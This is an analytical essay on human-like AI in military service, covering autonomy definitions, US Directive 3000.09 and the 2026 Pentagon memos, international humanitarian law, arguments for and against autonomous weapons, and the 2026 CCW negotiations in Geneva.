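# Human-like cognitive machines in military service: predictability, accountability and the pressure toward autonomy

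## What these machines are and where armed forces use them

A human-like cognitive machine does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as perceiving a scene, interpreting it, planning a response and learning from the result. The term does not imply consciousness. A machine can qualify by doing one narrow job, such as spotting artillery in drone footage, even if it can do nothing else. Armed forces now use such machines to recognise targets, sort surveillance, advise commanders and draft paperwork, and some appear to have let them choose targets. The US Department of Defense has more than 300 projects under way that use AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an account of a review by Congress's audit office.

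Military automation is much older than these machines. A pressure mine follows one rule, which is to explode when enough weight rests on its plate. The Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, follows a longer rule. Its radar tracks objects, its computer compares their speed and heading with preset limits, and in automatic mode it fires at any object that fits. Engineers wrote these rules and can read them. Developers train a modern target-recognition model on thousands of labelled images instead of writing its rules. They adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that turn a picture into a label, until its labels match theirs. The model may then recognise a half-hidden tank at an angle that no rule-writer foresaw. It may also fail on a picture that looks easy to a person, and engineers can't find out why by reading its code.

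Sophistication and autonomy are separate properties. A Phalanx in automatic mode fires without approval for each shot, yet it does almost nothing that resembles thought. A language model that summarises intercepted messages for a headquarters does a good deal of cognitive work but cannot fire anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, the American definitions rest mainly on the human role in choosing targets, not on how advanced the technology is, and states have agreed no international definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats this lack of agreement as a policy gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons.

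### How a system can change

Most military AI is static, meaning its parameters stay fixed until its makers change them. When the enemy adopts a new camouflage pattern, engineers ordinarily collect fresh footage, retrain the model, test it and send out a new version. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. A static model can become outdated as the battlefield changes, so someone has to keep checking it. Three of the ten project officials in the audit that KJZZ covered did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, though some of those projects were at an early stage.

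A system can also adapt through memory and context without any change to its parameters. A language model's output depends on the text it receives, including instructions, documents, the results of earlier steps and, in some products, notes saved from past sessions. The same model may rank the same targets differently if it is given a different intelligence file. Its behaviour can therefore change within hours, with no new version for testers to examine. The Pentagon already relies on context for office work. In a reposted news story, *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, describes loading papers onto GenAI.mil, the department's in-house AI platform, and getting a draft report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. It is far less clear how much memory the targeting tools carry from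 one task to the next.

Continual learning goes further, because the system keeps updating itself from new data after it is fielded. As far as public evidence shows, its use in weapons is still at the research stage. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, discusses two recent cases in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer claimed that ten drones, cut off from their communications link, had used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian officers who found a chip and cameras in the wreckage but apparently no antenna concluded that it had flown fully autonomously. Even if both accounts are right, Areej notes, the drones acted autonomously without adapting to battlefield data.

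### Three roles

A US directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The definition includes weapons that an operator can still override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a missile that homes on a chosen ship. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A drone sent to search a valley for any tank of a given type is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose both the valley and the type.

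Defensive guns of this kind have been in service for decades. It is less clear whether anyone has fielded an attack drone that carries out the whole attack alone. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform itself and that Russia's V2U drone has come closest. But it later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It describes narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, as routine there.

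A decision-support system analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action, and leaves the decision to a person. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon made a formal acquisition programme in March 2026. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Armed forces also use general-purpose language models for this work. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, models such as Anthropic's Claude can help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped to "orchestrate" 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in early 2026. "Orchestrate" could mean anything from sorting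 imagery to sequencing strikes, so it remains unclear how much the model decided.

An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools to act. In planning, it might query several databases, compare routes and write an order for an officer to sign. In a cyber operation, it might probe a network, read the response and choose the next probe. The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. Militaries disclose much less about their agents in cyber operations. The roles can also overlap in one product. An agent that prepares target files is doing decision support, but it becomes part of a weapon if someone gives it the power to launch.

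### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose the target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher at the edge of a village.

1. A surveillance drone films the road. A recognition model marks a shape in the frame, labels it "launcher" and attaches a score, say 0.87.
2. Battle-management software compares this detection with satellite images and other reports, and places a symbol on a shared map.
3. A decision-support system ranks the launcher against other candidates. An AI agent may gather the past week's imagery, check the location against a list of protected sites and draft the target file.
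4. A commander, often with a legal adviser, approves the strike, rejects it or asks for more information.
5. A staff officer, or the software, assigns a weapon, perhaps the nearest armed drone.
6. The drone attacks. A pilot may steer it all the way, or mark the launcher and leave the final approach to a homing function. An autonomous weapon would receive only an area and a description, and find the launcher itself.
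7. Another sensor films the result, and the information returns to the map.

With a human in the loop, nothing happens after step 3 until the commander approves. With a human on the loop, the software assigns targets to weapons while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a drone searches the area with no link to anyone, and the last human decision was to launch it. These labels describe individual steps better than whole systems. The commander at step 4 is in the loop, but machines assembled everything on the screen, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

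Much of this is still labor-intensive. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander. In its doctrine, the American military anticipates needing fewer people. Its targeting guidance, revised in April 2026 and reviewed by Bloomberg, describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which shifts the human from in the loop to on the loop. In the article, carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible because the passage in the guidance concerns the future.

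### The rules of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the three rules most relevant here. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these rules as customary law.

Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Part of this is recognition, such as telling a launcher from a farm truck, which machines can do. Other parts depend on conduct and context. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection at once. When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that he is. If a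 machine expresses its confidence as a score, such as 0.87, someone still has to set the threshold for how much doubt is too much.

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test is what a commander could reasonably expect, so an unlucky result does not by itself prove a violation. Software can estimate how many people are in the houses near a launcher. But it has no agreed scale for weighing harm to them against the value of destroying the launcher, because that value depends on the battle plan and can change within the hour.

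The duty to take precautions in attack applies before and during a strike. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The Iran campaign shows why verification matters. American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that, NOTUS reports, had been labelled a military facility because of outdated data. Bloomberg gave an estimate of 120 children killed. Neither account establishes that an AI system chose the school, but a recommendation based on an old database will repeat the database's errors, however good the model. The duty to cancel is also difficult to meet when a weapon is out of contact, because nobody can call it back.

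### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and last reissued, as far as is publicly known, in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service takes judgement to mean human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but not necessarily manual control, which leaves room for a great deal of autonomy. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made that point about the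 2012 version. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 text either, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the directive maintains a human in the loop. Allies use similar wording, such as "appropriate human oversight", which The Cove, an Australian Army site, quotes from British policy.

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming materiel such as missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. All covered weapons need realistic testing, and further testing after later changes. The directive's third section requires developmental and operational tests of any AI in a weapon, although NOTUS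 describes the directive as lacking testing protocols for AI. Lawyers must also complete a legal review before fielding.

The directive implicitly excludes decision-support systems through a clause that leaves out autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. The directive therefore applies when a weapon's own software ranks targets for its operator, but apparently not when a separate program in a headquarters does the same job for a hundred weapons. Bondar and Mande want to close this gap by extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets, since the directive's own test concerns what a system does, not what it is made of.

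On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also covers AI across national security, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December. The department may have revised the directive without publishing it. The law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of a change within 30 days, and the April targeting guidance took effect without public disclosure. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also plans a new four-star headquarters for the technology, which is due to reach initial operating capability by October 2027.

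Governments, lawyers and researchers hold three main positions on these machines. Some would adopt them quickly and rely on existing law to govern them. Others want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and limits the rest. A third group would let machines sense, advise and perhaps defend, but withhold the authority to kill until testing shows they are reliable. They disagree about whether anyone can predict, test and supervise a machine that learns, who is accountable when it kills the wrong people, and whether the speed of combat and the fear of falling behind leave states any real choice.

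## The case for rapid adoption under existing law

Supporters of rapid adoption include the current US administration, some military lawyers and a few philosophers. They argue that the side that adapts faster has the advantage in war, that international humanitarian law already governs every weapon, so states don't need new rules before they field new machines, and that an army that refuses a more accurate tool may kill people it could have spared. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

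### Adapting faster than the enemy

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for adopting military AI quickly in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The department issued three coordinated memos that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells the department to become an "AI-first" force. He wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. One of his seven showcase projects will develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to executing strikes. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

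Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He offers no evidence for this comparison and doesn't define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean that a system pursues what people intend. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which will meet monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. Contracts for AI must allow "any lawful use", a demand at the centre of the department's later dispute with Anthropic. Officials will measure deployment speed, usage and effect on missions. The unclassified text mentions civilians only as department employees who will get access to its AI models.

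When he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, Hegseth complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier he had signed a memo on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The case for speed is strong here because the danger to a base with no working defence against drones is obvious. The harm from a month's delay is much harder to estimate when the product is software that nominates targets, and Hegseth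 did not try to estimate it in January.

West, Keene and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article in the Australian Army's journal. They start with cases where fixed software failed. In one exercise, US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes, because its training data contained no people who moved like that. In mid-2022, new Russian camouflage and decoys confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Volunteer engineers working with soldiers retrained the model on new images, and a patch restored detection within days.

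West and colleagues want armies to update the models on their drones routinely, within 24 to 72 hours. A specialist unit would collect missed detections, retrain the model, test it in simulation and send it to the drones. Commanders would approve limits in advance, such as which types of model and mission settings the unit may change, and others could audit its work. Air forces already do something similar when they update the threat libraries on electronic-warfare aircraft. West and colleagues do not propose weapons that adapt during contact with the enemy, which they think is unrealistic with current technology. They also admit that Australia has no such unit, and that improvised patches can leave a force with mismatched software and no quality control.

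Even a small, authorised change can endanger civilians. West and colleagues suggest that a system's sensitivity to enemies might increase in periods of higher risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone's camera passes over 50 fighters and 950 civilians. At the normal setting, the model flags 90% of the fighters and 2% of the civilians, or 45 fighters and 19 civilians. At a more sensitive setting, it flags 96% of the fighters and 6% of the civilians, or 48 fighters and 57 civilians. The change finds three more fighters but flags 38 more civilians, who now outnumber the fighters flagged. The adjustment might take seconds, but working out how many more civilians it would flag would require data from the place where the drone is flying.

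### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

The April 2026 targeting doctrine envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it. It also forecasts that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. The forecast authorises nothing by itself. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revisions to a process of several years that drew on exercises and wargames, so the forecast isn't merely a product of Hegseth's enthusiasm. American policy was also permissive well before 2026, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz made clear to reporters, including Breaking Defense, when the Biden administration reissued Directive 3000.09.

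The doctrine warns that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. It tells the military not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official did not say which decisions are critical. If every strike counts as critical, the promise is incompatible with the fully autonomous systems foreseen in the doctrine. If only the decision to open an area to attack counts, a drone could choose its own targets there without breaking the promise.

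Analysts disagree about the presidential memorandum that followed in June. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first, while *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a more cautious, custodial stance. They differ partly because the first compares the memorandum with the Biden memorandum it replaced, while the second compares it with the greater freedom Donald Trump initially gave technology companies.

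Both can find support in the White House text. Trump tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced models available without delay. He also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and he gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing it. He defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would meet that definition, so it doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. The passage that holds commanders accountable covers only free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Attacks fall under a general requirement that AI comply with applicable laws.

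### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters argue that the law of armed conflict applies whatever the technology. A commander who deliberately attacks a crowded market commits the same violation with a shell, a piloted drone or an autonomous one. Military lawyers therefore ask separately whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether someone is using it unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or it causes superfluous injury. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) defend autonomous weapons on this basis in *Out of the Loop*. Even a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert or warships far out at sea, where the commander knows there are no civilians. Sparrow (2016) supports a prohibition in *Robots and respect*, but thinks that critics have underrated the ethical case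 for autonomous targeting in specific settings.

Schmitt and Thurnher were answering Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the law's requirements. One of its examples is a frightened civilian whom a soldier might mistake for a threat without understanding what the person intends. Human Rights Watch held that a robot could not understand this. The claim is partly a prediction about technology, and recognition software has improved greatly since 2012, although labelling objects better does not necessarily mean understanding intentions better. Proportionality is also difficult for software, because it has no agreed scale for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher's desert example avoids both problems, but they would arise in a city.

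Supporters are right that existing law covers these machines, though it is less clear that the law is sufficient. Commanders must follow its rules on attacks, but it sets no maximum error rate, no minimum amount of testing and no limit on how long a weapon may operate out of contact. The United States fills some of these gaps with a directive that it can rewrite or waive. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a philosopher's policy paper, opposes a ban but still recommends special standards of reliability for distinction and proportionality, and legal standards that let authorities assign responsibility to makers and users.

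### Arkin's humanitarian argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known moral case for these weapons. The thesis of Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* is that machines could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do. The US Army Research Office has supported some of his work on the subject, as Arkin acknowledges. His argument goes roughly like this:

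1. Soldiers commit war crimes and make fatal mistakes. The standard for a machine is therefore what soldiers actually do, not perfection.
2. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may fire to save his own life. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it is sure, even if the enemy destroys it.
3. A machine feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge, which are common reasons for unlawful killing.
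4. People under stress fit new information into the story they already expect. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending toward them, while the ship's own data showed it climbing.
5. A machine that works beside soldiers can record what everyone does and report crimes that comrades might hide.
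6. If machines break the law less often than soldiers, using them will spare civilians, even though the machines will still make errors.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin concludes that calls for a ban are premature and that there may even be a moral requirement to develop the technology. He presents this argument as conditional. Arkin (2014) leaves open how well such systems will comply with humanitarian law, although he does not think they need a human's full moral faculties to do so.

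Several of the advantages he lists don't depend on letting the machine choose whom to attack. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone is also out of danger and can wait for certainty. A camera can record a patrol's conduct without being attached to a weapon. Not every army will build machines that hold fire, either. Each army decides how much risk its machines should take, and one that is short of drones, or uses them to protect troops nearby, has reasons to let them shoot sooner.

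The lack of emotion has drawbacks as well as benefits. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on civilians out of pity or shame, and Human Rights Watch argues that removing people from the decision would weaken these non-legal protections for civilians. A machine's lack of anger also would not stop it from carrying out a plan its commander made in anger.

Arkin compares how often machines and soldiers break the law, but the total harm to civilians also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army carries out 100 attacks and wrongly kills civilians in 10 of them. If new software cuts that rate to 4% but lets the army carry out 500 attacks in the same period, 20 of them will wrongly kill civilians. The April doctrine predicts that AI will increase the tempo of operations. More attacks might also end a war sooner, which would save lives on both sides, but the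 error rate doesn't show whether they would.

Counting lives may be the wrong basis for the case. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends autonomous weapons through just war theory, which holds that a person's right not to be killed doesn't disappear because killing him would save two others. Simpson and Müller judge the weapons by whether they redistribute risk fairly. An army that replaces its patrols with robots might save ten soldiers and kill two more villagers. Fewer people die overall, but the villagers now bear a danger that the soldiers used to accept. Simpson and Müller think some autonomous weapons would pass this test. They also conclude that the public has a responsibility to regulate how companies design and build them, a stronger demand than Arkin's call for research.

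### Using AI to stop attacks

Trump's June memorandum lists operations that minimise harm to civilians among the benefits of AI. One way to pursue that benefit is to have software check targets before a strike. Targeting experts in the Bloomberg article on NDTV hope for automated checks, for example against Google Maps, that would flag possible anomalies for a person to review. The April doctrine describes AI that compares target data from several platforms to corroborate it. A map check might have flagged the Iranian school that American forces struck in early 2026, if a public map showed the school and someone had time to read the warning.

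Under other proposals, checks would continue after the commander approves a strike. In 2022 Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, suggested software that alerts the operator when more people appear near the target than the approved estimate allowed for. It could also look for protected symbols, such as a red cross on a roof. A designer could go further and have the software abort the attack itself, for example by steering a missile into an empty field when a child walks into view.

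Mistakes by a tool like this have different consequences from those of a tool that proposes targets. A false alarm delays or cancels a lawful strike, which can get soldiers killed. If the tool misses a civilian, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the tool, unless the operator has become careless and treats the lack of a warning as clearance. Armed forces could therefore adopt such checks quickly without giving any machine the authority to kill. They could also run one silently during real operations and record how often it was right, which would produce some of the evidence needed to support Arkin's argument.

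### Evidence from the field

No armed force appears to have published a comparison of civilian harm with and without AI support, let alone one that includes weapons that choose their own targets. A fair comparison would cover soldiers with ordinary equipment, soldiers with the new software, and the machine alone, all under similar conditions. If it left out the soldiers with the software, researchers could mistake the benefits of better sensors for benefits of autonomy.

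Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon provide some of the most relevant evidence so far, and they do not support the humanitarian claim. AP reports that American technology companies quietly helped Israel track targets, and that the number of civilians killed soared, raising fears that the tools had contributed. We cannot tell from the death toll alone how much was due to the software and how much to the number of bombs, the density of the population or the rules that commanders set. Still, anyone who expects precision software by itself to protect civilians has to explain why civilian deaths rose when an army had it.

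There is more evidence for quick adaptation. The Marine exercise and the Ukrainian patch suggest that models that are not updated fail against an inventive enemy, and that engineers can repair them in days. But both cases involved finding soldiers who were trying to hide, and West and colleagues do not report how often the repaired Ukrainian model mistook civilians for soldiers.

The claim that existing rules suffice also depends on somebody applying them. In the October 2026 audit that KJZZ covered, six of ten project officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon set out those principles in a 2021 memo but never turned them into a binding instruction. The division that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February,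 and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Ten projects are a small sample, but the staffing problem affects the whole department.

Some officers who would use these machines are more cautious than Hegseth. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he can see a future in which AI determines what to hit. According to AP, he added that people must be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

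### Other governments

Britain also considers existing law sufficient, but it has made firmer promises about human control. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, quotes an older government statement that Britain did not intend to develop systems without a "human hand" in the chain of command and control. The article accepts that a person should make the final decision for now, but questions whether this can or should last. In 2022 the government adopted looser wording, calling it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context.

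Russia, India and Israel have also resisted a treaty at the UN talks. Russia says existing law is sufficient, India has called a binding instrument premature, and Israel has stressed the possible humanitarian advantages of autonomy. In 2023 the United States took a middle course by launching a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI, which Russia and India did not join.

Britain and Australia have ratified Additional Protocol I, and its Article 36 obliges them to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. A minister in either country who waived that review would be breaking the treaty. The United States is not a party to the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. This difference matters a good deal for speed, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, which might include these reviews. There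 is no public sign that the board has waived one.

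## The case for binding prohibitions and limits

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, a coalition of campaign groups called Stop Killer Robots, and many governments. The coalition counted 98 such governments halfway through a conference in Geneva in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

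These supporters agree that existing law covers autonomous weapons but find it too general. For example, it doesn't settle whether a machine may pick out people to attack, so each government decides for itself. Austria's delegate warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

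### What the treaty would prohibit and what it would limit

The ICRC proposed two-part rules in 2021, and most supporters of binding rules favour something close to them. The first part would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. The second part would let armed forces use other autonomous weapons within limits. They could use them only against certain kinds of target, such as objects that are military by nature. They would also have to limit how long a weapon operates and the area it covers, and keep a person able to supervise it and switch it off. The Stop Killer Robots coalition words the first part differently and wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

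A warship's Phalanx gun would be lawful under this scheme because it fires at objects close to the ship, for the seconds that an attack lasts, while a sailor watches and can stop it. A small drone that circles over a town and attacks anyone its camera classifies as an armed man would be illegal because it targets people, even if the army confined it to one street for ten minutes and had an operator watch the whole flight.

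The reason for drawing the line there is mostly practical. An anti-ship missile is a military object whatever anyone nearby is doing. But a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals, and whether he is a lawful target can depend on what he is doing. Even with this line, an autonomous drone could attack a tank and kill its crew, provided the army respected the limits on time, area and supervision.

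The prohibition on unpredictable weapons depends on how well users understand the weapon, regardless of what it attacks. Suppose the ship's gun kept revising, while at sea, its model of what a hostile radar track looks like. The captain might no longer know what it would fire at next month, which would make the gun illegal even though its barrel, ammunition and intended targets had not changed. The proposal sets no numerical limit on unpredictability, and this omission matters a great deal for machines that learn.

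### The dignity argument

Some supporters would want the prohibition on targeting people even if the machines rarely made mistakes. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, made this case in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, took it to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He asked states to halt work on these weapons until they had agreed on rules.

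The argument starts from the idea that whoever decides to kill a person must weigh the loss of that life against the reason for taking it, which requires some grasp of what death means. Soldiers have this because they will die themselves and have usually lost people they knew. A recognition model only produces a score. If the score triggers the shot, nobody has considered this man's life, and the army has removed him as it would an obstacle. On this view, the army wrongs him even if he is a lawful target and the machine identified him correctly. Asaro compares the decision with a trial, where a verdict is legitimate partly because people capable of understanding the defendant reached it.

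The dignity argument supports tight limits on time and area more clearly than it supports a complete prohibition. Bombs and mines understand nothing, just like autonomous weapons. Asaro and Heyns can answer that a bomb doesn't choose its target, because a person chose the building and could have thought about who was inside. This answer works less well for artillery, since a gunner who fires at a map reference may know nothing about the people there. If it is enough that his commander thought about that place at that hour, then a commander who opens one field to an autonomous weapon for ten minutes has done nearly as much, while one who releases it over a whole district for a week has not.

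Mines are a better comparison, because nobody chooses the person who steps on one. Supporters of a new treaty welcome the comparison because most states have renounced anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty. But the governments that signed acted mainly because mines went on maiming civilians for decades after wars ended. Their decision is good evidence that states will give up a weapon that kills without a human choosing the victim, but it does little to show that they were concerned about dignity.

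Other critics say that the victim's interest is in not being killed, and that what his killer thinks is worth nothing to him. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher made a similar argument in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016). If soldiers would wrongly kill ten villagers in an operation and machines would wrongly kill six, someone who rejects the machines on grounds of dignity has to explain to the four who would have survived why it is better for them to be killed by human mistake.

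Defenders reply that people care about how others treat them as well as about what happens to them. A judge who convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin has wronged him, even though he belongs in prison. The analogy is imperfect because an enemy soldier has no right to a hearing, and the law lets an attacker kill him in his sleep without considering him as an individual. Heyns has a better answer, which is that a person who looks at a target and deliberates may decide not to shoot even where the law allows it. The target has a strong interest in that chance of mercy, but nobody seems to have measured how often soldiers show it.

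The dignity argument also fits the two-part proposal less well than its supporters suggest. A machine cannot grasp the lives of a tank's crew either, yet the proposal lets it kill them. The difficulty of judging who is a lawful target explains the distinction between people and objects much better than dignity does. The case for the distinction would therefore weaken if machines became very good at making that judgment. Such progress would not affect the dignity argument or the objection about the four villagers.

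### What the expert group agreed in September

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add protocols for particular weapons, such as mines or blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. In 2023, 14 states, among them Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, sponsored a draft sixth protocol on autonomous weapons (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2023). Later that year the parties gave a group of government experts the more modest task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (UN, 2025).

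The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official papers, describes its contents. The experts characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They excluded attacks where the person planning or carrying one out decides the specific target and timing. They wrote that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and that states should operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command. States should also set suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale, make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible, and guard against biased data and automation bias.

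The experts' report includes much of the second half of the ICRC's proposal, in soft form, but omits most of the first half. The ICRC complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of existing law and had not agreed on the content of any new prohibition. It added that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. France's delegate told the September meeting that the report contained "clear prohibitions", but he was probably referring to those that existing law imposes.

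Austria's delegate blamed a few delegations for deleting important paragraphs at the last minute. The US delegate, by contrast, praised the agreed passages on control and human judgement, and said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review a modified weapon. France also listed the review of modified systems as unfinished, along with limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Those gaps matter most for machines that adapt after deployment, and the agreed elements do little to address them.

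### The November conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with the experts' report up for consideration, and Guterres asked by video for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of the year.

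The United States had already submitted a paper arguing for a non-binding document, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice changed. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and proposed five more years of work, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead wanted a binding protocol, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. The American point about revision is fair for a technology that changes every few months, but governments can also easily abandon a document that they can easily revise, so it offers little to a state that fears its rivals' weapons.

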